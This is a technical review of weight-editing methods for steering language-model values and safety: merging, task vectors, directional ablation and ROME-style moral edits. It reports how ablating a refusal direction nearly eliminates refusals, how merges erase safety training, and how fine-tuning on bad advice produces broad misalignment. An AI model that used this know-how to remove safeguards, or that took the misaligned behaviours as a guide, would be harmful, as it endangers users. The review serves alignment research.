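The share of safe answers from a medical Llama model rose from 67.8% to 99.7% on one set of harmful prompts and from 30% to 98% on another. Its average accuracy on medical tests barely changed, from 61.4% to 61.3%. Training the medical model to prefer safe answers did worse on both safety and accuracy, even when the researchers trained all its weights (89.6% safe answers and 58.6% accuracy).

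The average stayed stable, but some individual scores changed. The finance version's accuracy fell from 74% to 68% on a test of questions about financial reports and rose from 66% to 74% on a sentiment test. The method also failed on a mathematics model, making it worse at mathematics and less safe. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is more sensitive to weight changes than factual knowledge is, which would explain the decline in mathematics but not the decline in safety.

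### A tenth of the base model

The alignment vector seems to need to be applied at full strength. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blended assistants with their base models and succeeded in reducing overconfidence, which assistant training had sharply increased. They also tested the blends for safety on ToxiGen, which measures toxicity (higher scores are safer), and WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge (lower scores are safer).

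| Share of assistant weights | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0% | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Mixing in only one tenth of the base model erased about two thirds of the difference between assistant and base on ToxiGen for Gemma, and all of it for Qwen. Hazardous knowledge barely changed, presumably because both original models have it. Gemma also followed instructions almost as well in this blend, scoring 76.2% compared with 77.1% for the pure assistant. A developer who checked only that the blend still behaved like an assistant would have missed the loss on ToxiGen.

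The ToxiGen scores may make the change look more sudden than it is. Gemma scores exactly 43.2 at 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% assistant weights, which looks more like the lowest score the test can give than evidence that the four models are equally toxic. Hu and colleagues argue that any blend is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. Their Qwen figures do not quite support this, since every blend scored slightly lower on ToxiGen than the base model.

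Raising the strength past 1 is not a way to get extra safety, because it can damage the model's abilities. When the strength rose from 1.1 to 2, the assistant's score for following instructions fell from 75% to 10%, and its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 55% to under 1%. Personality vectors still worked at strength 2, perhaps because fine-tuning on a set of dialogues changes a model much less than turning it into an assistant does.

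### Blends of misaligned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions about boredom or dinner parties. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested whether it persists after merging. They merged only adapters, the small matrices that LoRA trains.

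Merging an adapter trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice kept 83–96% of the broad misalignment at every proportion tested. An equal blend kept 95% on Qwen2.5-14B and 92% on Llama-3.1-8B. An equal blend of the medical adapter and a harmless one kept about 1%.

The merge result could mean that the two harmful adapters change the weights in a common direction, but it doesn't establish this. If one update is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (1, 0, 1), their average is (1, 0.5, 0.5), so the shared part stays at full strength and the rest is halved. But two adapters could also change quite different weights and still push the activations the same way, in which case two half-strength pushes would add up to a full one.

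The direct evidence that misaligned models have something in common comes from their activations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds on earlier findings that separately trained misaligned models have similar activation directions for misalignment. It inserts the fine-tuned output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) into the base model to find which heads contribute most to that direction. Three of the five most important head locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. This makes shared weight changes more plausible, but heads in the same location may still have changed differently in each model.

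*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that models trained on advice or general chat had similar misalignment directions, but these had little in common with the directions from models trained on code, and sometimes pointed the opposite way. Ablating a medical model's own direction made it less misaligned, but ablating the direction from a model trained on insecure code made the medical model more misaligned. Zhou and Rodolà merged only models trained on bad advice, so merging a bad-advice model with an insecure-code model could give very different results.

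Diluting a misaligned adapter with a harmless one reduces broad misalignment faster than the narrow harm the adapter was trained on. With 40% of the harmless adapter mixed in, the medical Qwen model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad answers to medical questions. Someone who tested the blend only with general questions might conclude that it was safe. TIES removed more of both than averaging did. With 10% of the harmless adapter, the model kept 48% of its broad misalignment under TIES and 85% under averaging.

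These results help explain why one unsafe model could make Hammoud and colleagues' merges unsafe, while one harmless adapter could correct a misaligned model here. Merging tends to weaken behavior that only one component has. In Hammoud and colleagues' merges that behavior was refusing dangerous requests, and here it was giving sinister answers, both of which fine-tuning had added. This isn't a strict rule, since the three-model merge lost safety training that all three models had to some degree.

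### Better scores and worse text

Merging can also make a model's text degenerate locally even when its overall performance appears to improve. Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) report this in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*. They used merging to move models towards different human preferences, and tested three methods (adding task vectors, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES) on sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

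An average can hide this. If 95 of 100 answers improve by 2 points and the other 5 drop by 30, the mean still rises by 0.4.

*MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports an extreme case. They trained four adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one each for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They merged the adapters once by plain averaging and once with a variant of TIES that gives more weight to changes in the direction that training on the adapter's value would favour.

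| Test | Original model | Plain average | TIES variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers that a judge model preferred | 29.8% | 31.2% | 0.3% |
| Following checkable instructions | 39.7% | 34.9% | 20.0% |
| Preferring the honest answer | 49.2% | 67.2% | 52.5% |
| Preferring the helpful answer | 39.0% | 59.3% | 45.8% |
| Picking the true answer | 33.7% | 45.0% | 36.5% |

In the last three tests, the model only has to assign a higher probability to one ready-made answer than to another. On those tests, the TIES variant made the model more honest, more helpful and more truthful. But when the model had to write its own answers, they almost never won. A value edit evaluated only with multiple-choice questions could therefore look successful even if it had made the model useless.

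Kim and Lee repaired the merge with further training, after which it did better than the plain average, but it was no longer a training-free edit. Without that training, the plain average did better. This agrees with a much larger comparison, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2026), in which Hitit and colleagues tested six merging methods on four models, with twelve fine-tuned versions of each. Methods designed to reduce interference typically brought no notable improvement over the base model.

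### Compromise, mixture or loss

Suppose a developer merges a model that always tells the truth with one that always spares people's feelings. The merged model might give tactful but honest answers throughout. It might instead be blunt about business plans and flattering about poems, or it might always flatter. An average honesty score can't distinguish the first two outcomes, because a model that scores 5 out of 10 on every prompt has the same average as one that scores 9 on half of them and 1 on the rest.

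The best evidence for a compromise comes from style and personality. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) fine-tuned pairs of models towards opposite ends of a style and blended them. The style score followed the blending weight, even somewhat beyond the two original models, until the output became unstable. Single personality vectors behaved similarly. But these are average scores, and neither experiment required the model to choose between two things it valued.

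Kim and Lee's plain average is closer to a test of several values at once. The merged model improved on three values but did somewhat worse than the original on the fourth, following checkable instructions, even though one of the four adapters had been trained for that. The same loss occurred on three of the four models they tested. These four values do not conflict much, however, and truth and tact would presumably conflict more. When Kim and Lee calculated how each value would change the original model's weights, at least one of the four changes differed in sign from the others on about 71% of the weights they examined, compared with the 87.5% expected if the signs were random.

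When Zhou and Rodolà diluted the medical adapter, the harm lasted longer on medical questions than on others, so the mixture depended on the prompt. Something similar could happen with values. If one parent model learned honesty mostly from reviewing essays, the merged model might remain honest about essays but become evasive about everything else.

Safety training is the most likely to be lost outright, and the proportions in which the weights are mixed don't reliably predict the loss. Mixing in a tenth of the base model undid most of the safety training's effect as measured by ToxiGen, while a tenth of a harmless adapter removed only about a fifth of the misalignment. To find out which outcome a merge has produced, a developer would need to give both parents and the merged model the same set of conflicts, have them answer in their own words, and compare the answers prompt by prompt.

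Merging two models may also fail to produce an ability that a model learns only by training on both tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà studied models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. One had learned to classify activations, another had learned to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third had learned both tasks together. On a new task, extracting a secret word that another model was concealing, the third model succeeded 23.7% of the time. Neither of the other two exceeded 9.5%, and no merge of them exceeded 12.6%. Knowing when honesty should give way to kindness could be a similar ability. If a model learns it only from examples that involve both values, merging an honest model with a kind one won't produce it.

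## Removing a direction from the weights, then fine-tuning the model

Directional ablation needs no second trained model, unlike task-vector subtraction and merging, and researchers can write it into the weights exactly. Because the edit is so simple, they can also measure how much of it remains after fine-tuning.

### Deleting a component by arithmetic

As before, ablation subtracts an activation's component along a unit vector, here called d:

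h′ = h − d(d·h)

Take d = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1). The component along d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so

h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along d, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Ablating a second time would change nothing.

To avoid running extra code at every token, a developer can build the subtraction into the matrices that produce the activation. A matrix W that writes to the residual stream turns its input z into Wz. Ablating that output gives

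Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

The edited matrix W′ = W − ddᵀW gives the same output as applying W and then subtracting the component along d. Each column of W is the output when one input is 1 and the others are 0. The edit removes the component along d from every column, and every output is a weighted sum of the columns, so no output of W′ has a component along d. If the developer edits everything that writes to the residual stream, the stream never has a component along d.

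A factor a between 0 and 1 makes the edit partial: W′ = W − a(ddᵀW). With a = 0.5, the example becomes (1.4, 0.2), whose component along d is 1 instead of 2.

### Why amplification can't create a trait

Changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens the direction instead:

W′ = W + a(ddᵀW)

With a = 1, (2, 1) becomes (3.2, 2.6), and its component along d doubles from 2 to 4. But (0.8, −0.6) has no component along d, so amplification leaves it unchanged however large a is. Adding 2d, as a steering vector would, turns it into (2, 1). Amplification can therefore strengthen a trait already active in the model's processing of a prompt, but only addition can introduce one that is absent. If an activation points away from d, amplification pushes it further away.

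Adding a direction is harder to build into the weights than removing one. A steering vector adds the same amount to every activation, which no change to a matrix can do, because a matrix always turns a zero input into a zero output. The edit needs a bias, a constant vector that a layer adds after multiplying by its matrix. *Why Steering Works* therefore writes steering as a change to the bias and leaves the matrix alone. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes the usual feed-forward block in models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen without a bias, so a developer may have to add one.

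### When an activation edit can stand in for a weight update

Adila and colleagues worked out when a change to the activations can have the same effect as fine-tuning the weights. A feed-forward block first computes a list of hidden values m from its input, then multiplies them by an output matrix W_out. If fine-tuning changes all the block's weights slightly, its output changes by approximately

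(ΔW_out)m + W_out(Δm)

Steering the block's input changes only m, so it produces only the second term. It can match an update to the inner matrices if some shift in the input has the same effect on m. It generally can't match an update to W_out because, as Adila and Cooper (2025) point out in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, it can't produce vectors outside the existing range of W_out.

Steering the feed-forward block's output removes that obstacle, but it does not change what attention and earlier layers have added to the residual stream. In a small Llama model, the feed-forward output was 40–70% as large as the layer's full output. The best place to steer is therefore after the block's output is added back to the stream.

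The match is only "first-order", which means that it holds for small changes. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, go the other way, turning fine-tuned weight updates into steering vectors, and prove a limit on the error:

error ≤ ½ × curvature × strength²

Here curvature measures how far the activations depart from a straight line as the update gets stronger. Doubling the strength can quadruple the error. Using the same vector for every prompt adds a second error, because the ideal shift depends on the prompt.

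Adila and colleagues avoided the second error by training small adapters that compute a different shift for each activation. Averaged over six tests of reasoning and mathematics, the adapters came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters. (The conference abstract of *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives 0.4% to 1.5%.) With one fixed vector per layer, the gap was 1.7 to 4.7 points. The vectors and adapters were all trained, and the tests measured skill, so the results are weak evidence of how well an untrained vector can imitate fine-tuning on a value.

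However good an adapter is, it can't reproduce every effect of fine-tuning if it acts after a layer's output has been added to the residual stream. Suppose the layer adds F = 1 to a stream of x = 2 for one input, and F = 2 to x = 1 for another. Fine-tuning that doubles F gives 4 and 5. The adapter receives 3 in both cases, so it must produce the same result for both inputs.

A developer can embed an ablation in the weights exactly, whatever the size of the change, by replacing W with W − ddᵀW. But removing a direction from every layer may not be a small change, so the equivalence with fine-tuning, which holds for small changes, does not guarantee that the ablated model will behave like one fine-tuned to drop the behaviour.

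### Testing whether a behaviour needs its direction

Steering a model towards a direction can show that the direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour. Testing whether it is also necessary requires removing it and seeing whether the behaviour stops. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports both tests for one behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B: asking the user for clarification instead of answering.

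The prompts were requests with a mild conflict of values, such as comforting a friend whose father has just died. Llama's response to 42 of the 100 was a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali built a mean-difference vector between the prompts that led to a clarifying question and those that led to an answer, using activations at layer 40 of 80 just before the response began. The direction came from half the prompts, and the tests used the other half.

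The rate of clarification requests rose steadily with the strength of the added direction, from 0% at the most negative setting to 40% with no steering and 86% at the most positive. The text stayed fluent even at the strongest setting, where the added vector was about as long as a typical activation at that layer.

Jalal-Kamali then ablated the direction at all 80 layers while the model ran, and repeated the experiment with the two halves of the prompts exchanged:

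| Clarification requests, out of 50 prompts | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 21 | 23 |
| Ablating the fitted direction | 9 | 5 |
| Ablating a random direction | 19 | 23 |

The direction carries most of the behaviour, but it isn't strictly necessary, since some requests for clarification survived without it. The two halves also gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. A direction from a regularised classifier separated the test prompts about equally well, but its two versions had a similarity of only 0.29. Success at telling examples apart is thus weak evidence that one has found a stable direction. (Reliability varies between concepts too: Cho and colleagues had to subtract a moral direction twice to get a dependable effect.)

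The random control shows that deleting an arbitrary direction is not enough to remove the behaviour. It changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half and 44 of 50 in the other, but it was probably a much weaker intervention than the real one. In a stream of 8,192 numbers, a random direction typically captures only about 1% of an activation's length, whereas a direction fitted to real differences between activations may capture far more. A fairer control would delete an unrelated direction that captures as much of the activation's length as the fitted one.

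A single random direction can also mislead by having an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering along a random direction lowered the target measure by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. The intended directions had much larger effects, but it is hard to know how large an effect to expect by chance without testing several random directions.

It is also unclear what the clarification direction represents. A classifier trained on Llama 70B's activations predicted with 87% accuracy whether Llama would ask for clarification (chance is 50%). A similar classifier reached 72% using activations from a 1-billion-parameter model that had never produced these answers, presumably because some prompts are more ambiguous than others. Ablating the direction might therefore stop the model from asking by making it less sensitive to ambiguity. For someone editing values,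 that differs from making the model more willing to answer, even though the number of clarification requests would be the same.

### Five edited models and two kinds of further training

Jalal-Kamali's ablation worked only while the code that applied it was running. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) wrote their edits into the weights and then trained the models further, as a company that downloads an open-weight model might. They made two separate edits to each of five assistant models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

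The tests of both edits measured behaviours rather than values. One edit weakened the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, and its test measured the share of 100 harmful prompts that the model declined, according to a judge model. The other edit amplified a direction for brevity, with strengths that varied by layer because uniform amplification at a = 1 produced degenerate text. Its test measured the average length of answers to 300 broad questions, each followed by an instruction to be very brief. That instruction suits the method because amplification can only strengthen brevity that is already present in the activations.

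Glass and colleagues then trained each edited model in two separate ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate about 262,000 example answers from the public OpenOrca collection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model wrote its own answers, and a second model trained on human preferences scored them. Both datasets contained a little that opposed the refusal edit, though neither was chosen to counteract the edits. Glass and colleagues estimate that about 0.1% of the OpenOrca answers are refusals, and in the RLHF run, the scoring model gave low scores to answers that complied with harmful prompts.

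The refusal rates were:

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then RLHF | Unedited, then supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
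| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The edit initially worked in every model. RLHF left its effect almost intact, but supervised fine-tuning removed 69% of it on average.

Fine-tuning badly weakened the edit, but the last column suggests that the edit still had an effect. Glass and colleagues describe the reversal in SOLAR as complete because its refusal rate ended slightly above where it started. But the same training raised refusal in the unedited SOLAR model from 0.60 to 0.79, so the edited one, at 0.62, still refused less than it would have without the edit. Across all the models, refusal after fine-tuning averaged 0.61 with the edit and 0.94 without it.

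The two runs don't establish that RLHF is gentler than supervised fine-tuning. They used different data, and the RLHF run had fewer than half as many steps and one-tenth the learning rate, so it may simply have changed the models less. Glass and colleagues therefore decline to compare the two methods.

The brevity edit held up better on average, but the models differed widely. The figures are average lengths in tokens:

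| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models stayed as brief as before or became briefer. SOLAR lost the entire effect, and Qwen lost 71% of it, though Qwen's answers were so short to begin with that this amounts to only about 10 tokens.

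Unedited models put through the same RLHF averaged 95.9 tokens, so RLHF alone does not explain the short answers in the last column. The paper gives no such control for length after supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on OpenOrca may make any Llama model more concise, in which case the edit contributed less than the table suggests.

### Whether opposing data explains the loss

Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit wears off to the extent that later training works against it. OpenOrca contains refusals but few examples that contradict brevity, and refusal came back more than length did. The refusal results fit this explanation well, because supervised fine-tuning barely changed refusal in the unedited Llama and Qwen models but raised it a great deal in the edited ones.

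The data can't fully explain the brevity, because the same data that left the Llama models' answers short restored SOLAR's to their full length. Architecture, earlier training and the exact form of the edit could all matter, but they are hard to separate because nearly every combination was run only once. Repeating one of the RLHF conditions five times gave refusal rates between 0.13 and 0.16, which suggests that chance has only a small effect, at least in that condition.

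The supervised run contained roughly 260 refusals, based on the estimate of 0.1%. If those examples caused refusal to return, very little data undid most of the edit. But the other 99.9% may have contributed too, because answers written in an ordinary assistant's style could bring back other habits of ordinary assistants, including refusal. Nobody has tested this by training the edited models on the same collection with the refusals removed, or with ten times as many.

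A developer who edits a model's weights to reduce flattery can't control what other people later train the model on, and collections of assistant answers probably contain plenty of flattery. If a few hundred examples are enough to undo the edit, it would wear off during routine fine-tuning. An edit that pushes a model towards what those collections already contain should last much longer.

### Refusal returned while the edit stayed in place

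One might expect refusal to return because training puts the deleted component back into the weights. Glass and colleagues tested this with a recovery ratio. For a matrix W, the row vector dᵀW records how strongly each input makes the matrix write along d. The ratio compares the length of this vector in the original, edited and fine-tuned models:

ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) ÷ (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

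A ratio of 0 means the matrix writes no more strongly along d than it did just after the edit, and a ratio of 1 means it has regained its original strength. The ratio averaged 0.004 over all 20 runs and was below 0.02 in every run. It did not predict how much of the behaviour returned (the correlation was 0.23, which could easily be due to chance).

The length of dᵀW alone can't show whether fine-tuning is restoring the original pattern. Suppose dᵀW was (3, 4), with length 5, and full ablation set it to (0, 0). If fine-tuning then adds (0.04, −0.03), with length 0.05, the ratio of the new length to the original is 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01. But that addition is perpendicular to (3, 4), so it restores none of what the edit removed. Adding (0.03, 0.04) would give the same ratio but would reverse 1% of the edit.

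To distinguish the two, Glass and colleagues calculated how much of the edit the fine-tuning update cancels. With E for the edit and U for the update, both treated as long lists of numbers:

share reversed = −(U·E) ÷ (E·E)

The share would be 100% if U were exactly −E, but it averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79% in any run. In the six runs with full ablation, the cosine similarity between the update along d and the original pattern averaged 0.071, an angle of about 86°. Training changed how the matrices write along d about 2.9 times as much as it changed how they write along random directions, but most of that change had a different pattern from the one the edit had deleted.

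This is good evidence that the behaviour can return without training reversing the edit. It is weaker evidence that training tends not to reverse edits, because the updates were too small to do so. In the supervised runs after the refusal edit, the change along d averaged about 2% of the original strength, so it could have reversed only about 2% of a full ablation even if all of it had opposed the edit. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are also usually nearly perpendicular, so a small cosine similarity is expected anyway.

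The weights had to change very little for refusal to return. Finding the edit intact in a fine-tuned model is therefore almost no evidence that the model still behaves as intended, and Glass and colleagues recommend testing the behaviour again after any further training.

### How the behaviour might have found another way

Glass and colleagues suggest that the models developed other mechanisms that work around the edit, but they did not trace them. At least two explanations fit their measurements. Refusal may now depend on other directions and no longer on d. Or the edited matrices may be writing along d again in response to different inputs, since a small change in the weights can have a large effect on an activation that lines up with it. Ablating d again after fine-tuning would help distinguish the two, because refusal would fall if it still depended on d and stay high otherwise. They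 expect it to stay high but did not run the test.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found a similar return in a different setting. In *BLOCK-EM*, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment. They added a penalty whenever training strengthened misalignment through any of 20 internal features at layer 20 of 32. After one pass through the data, the strongest penalty cut broad misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, though 12% of answers were then incoherent. With more passes, misalignment gradually came back despite the penalty.

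Freezing the layers after the penalty did not prevent misalignment from returning. Replacing the layer 20 activation with the original model's for every generated token eliminated it. So the signal was already present by layer 20, in a form the 20 penalised features didn't cover. A new search found more features at that layer that could also control misalignment, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower during long training.

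This makes rerouting through other directions a plausible explanation for the return of refusal, but the cases differ. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their model only on bad advice, whereas refusals were a tiny part of OpenOrca. Their model was also learning a new behaviour, while the edited models had already learned to refuse, and a behaviour learned earlier may be easier to restore. According to *Feature Drift* (2026), fine-tuning mostly recombines features that a model already has, and the features that mediate refusal in a chat model already exist in its base model, where they respond to other things. If so, deleting one direction leaves many features from which training can rebuild refusal.

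An alternative is to keep ablating the direction throughout fine-tuning. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports that this cut misaligned answers tenfold without harming performance on the data the model was trained on. Ablating at every step stops training from using the direction, whereas training can change an edit made only to the starting weights. But this protects a model only if whoever trains it applies the ablation, which a developer can't ensure after releasing the weights.

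## Rank-one edits of moral judgements

Directional ablation changes what a layer can output, whatever the prompt. Another kind of weight edit changes what the model produces for a particular input, such as the name of a landmark. Researchers developed these edits to correct facts, but some hope to use them more widely. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) describes the most ambitious goal as control over what models believe, including beliefs about "moral values or worthy goals to pursue".

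### A matrix as a store of keys and values

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME edits W, the output matrix of a feed-forward block. Meng and colleagues treat the vector of activations that W multiplies as a key, k, and the output Wk as the value stored under that key, using "value" in the database sense rather than the moral one. When the model processes "Space Needle", the key identifies the landmark, and the value carries what the model has learned about it, such as its location in Seattle.

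To decide where to edit, they scrambled the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, then restored the original activations one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Apart from the activations just before the answer, those in the middle layers at the last token of the name mattered most. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward blocks.

Suppose we want the key k\* to return a new value v\*. Let K hold the keys that W already handles and V their values, one per column, and assume that W fits them with the smallest possible squared error. Changing W by Δ then adds exactly ‖ΔK‖² to that error. The best edit is the Δ with the smallest ‖ΔK‖² that satisfies

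(W + Δ)k\* = v\*

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this into ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ is an unknown column vector. Solving for Δ, and using the condition above to find Λ, gives

Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The result is one column times one row, so the edit has rank one.

If W and C are both the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1), then W returns (1, 0) for the key (1, 0) before the edit, so Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Adding Λk\*ᵀ to W gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). This matrix returns (0, 1) for the key (1, 0), as intended, and still returns (0, 1) for the key (0, 1). But the edit also changes the output for any subject whose key overlaps with the edited one. For example, the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4).

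The matrix C reduces this leak by pushing the edit into directions that other keys seldom use. Suppose k\* = (0.6, 0.8) and C is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, because other keys use the second direction more heavily. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.6, 0.2), and the key (0, 1) receives 0.2 ÷ 0.52 = 38% of the full change, compared with 80% if C were the identity. But the rarely used key (1, 0) receives 115% instead of 60%. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text.

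ROME uses optimisation only to find the new value, an output vector that makes the model give the new answer while barely changing how it continues "[subject] is a".

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) by inserting 7,500 false facts one at a time. The new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96% when they reworded the question. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer remained more likely in 75% of cases, compared with 78% before editing. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, and it still gave astronomy as the field of the physicist Robert Millikan. Edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's answer about the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it gives for Seattle.

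### Choosing an input or an output

Directional ablation is also a rank-one edit, with column −d and row dᵀW. In ROME, the developer chooses a subject, which determines the row, and the column is then set to produce the desired output. In ablation, the developer instead chooses the output direction d, which determines the column, and the row comes from the existing weights. Ablation therefore changes the output for every input whose original output had a component along d. With W equal to the identity and d = (0.6, 0.8), ablation changes the output for the key (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), and for the key (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (−0.48, 0.36). Neither new output has a component along d.

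Each ROME edit targets a specific subject, but a value such as honesty applies to many, including exams, tax returns and poems. Editing a value this way therefore means changing the model's judgement of one kind of act and hoping that the change spreads to others.

### Calling cheating creative

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) edited 1,200 moral judgements, 300 for each of four ethical frameworks. Deontology judges acts by rules, care ethics by how they respond to other people's needs, virtue ethics by the character they show, and utilitarianism by their effect on overall well-being. GPT-4 wrote the acts, a conventional judgement of each and an unusual replacement. For example, one edit changes what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". The replacements are deliberately odd because a method that can overturn a conventional judgement should also be able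 to make the corrections a developer would want.

They compared ROME with four other methods on GPT2-XL. Two involve training: fine-tuning one layer, and LoRA. The other two leave the model's weights alone: SERAC sends questions that match a stored edit to a second model, and IKE puts examples of the edit in the prompt. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how reliably the model gave the new judgement:

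| Method | Original sentence | Verb reworded | Act reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

ROME worked fairly well when a paraphrase replaced a word such as "demonstrates" with "showcases". It usually failed when the paraphrase described the act itself differently, such as "bending the rules during an exam" instead of "cheating". Ripa and Davies attribute this to the key, which they computed from the last token of the original description. A new description has a different key, and if the two keys barely overlap, the edit has little effect.

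Because LoRA succeeded, they suggest that models may spread moral reasoning over more of their parameters than facts. ROME's low score is weak evidence for this because Meng and colleagues' tests of factual edits had no counterpart to rewording the act. Their paraphrases kept the subject's name, which makes them comparable to rewording the verb, where ROME did much better.

On a smaller set of broader acts, ROME scored somewhat higher for reworded acts on the larger Llama-2-7b (0.47) than on GPT2-XL (0.30). Making many edits at once with MEMIT, an extension of ROME, hardly changed the pattern. MEMIT made all 300 edits for each framework in a single batch and averaged 0.93 on the original sentences but only 0.26 on reworded acts.

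Ripa and Davies's tests support the claim that editing can change the words with which a model completes a sentence, but not their broader conclusion that it can change a model's moral outlook under several ethical frameworks. None of the edits moves a model from one framework to another, and some hardly concern morality, such as the one that makes the model say that funding wildlife conservation protects "tourism" instead of "biodiversity". For care ethics and virtue ethics, the unedited model also gave the old and new judgements almost equal probabilities on average, so many of these edits had no firm judgement to overturn.

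### Near-perfect scores for leaving other judgements alone

For each edit, Ripa and Davies also wrote ten prompts about other acts that the old judgement still fits. Every method got a perfect score on their first measure, whether the model's response stayed the same. They then measured the average change in the probability of a judgement, which was only 0.0004 for ROME and 0.0027 for IKE, the worst method.

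They rightly doubt that this test is good enough. If the unedited model gives the judgement "irresponsibility" a probability of 0.001, even an edit that reduced it to zero would change it by only 0.001. A score near zero could therefore mean either that the edit left the other judgements intact or that the model was already unlikely to use those words.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, recommend comparing the model's full set of next-token probabilities before and after an edit. This would also detect when an edit makes the model predict "creativity", or any other word, in the wrong place. They found that strengthening the part of the editing formula that protects other knowledge changed the usual specificity scores only slightly. Those scores compare the edited model's answers with a fixed list of correct answers, which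 often differed from the model's own answers even before editing.

### Tying a word to a name

Negating a sentence is a simple way to check whether an edit changed a judgement or only tied a word to a phrase. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested factual edits this way in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, using nine editing methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". When the edit used the negated sentence instead, the models also completed the sentence without "not" with "English".

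All nine methods failed the negation test on all four datasets. They also did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true than when it had to produce the new word. The researchers suspect that the editing objective links the end of the subject's name to the new word and gives little weight to the words between them. If moral edits work the same way, a model edited to call cheating creative might also say that cheating does *not* illustrate creativity, but Ripa and Davies did not test negated sentences.

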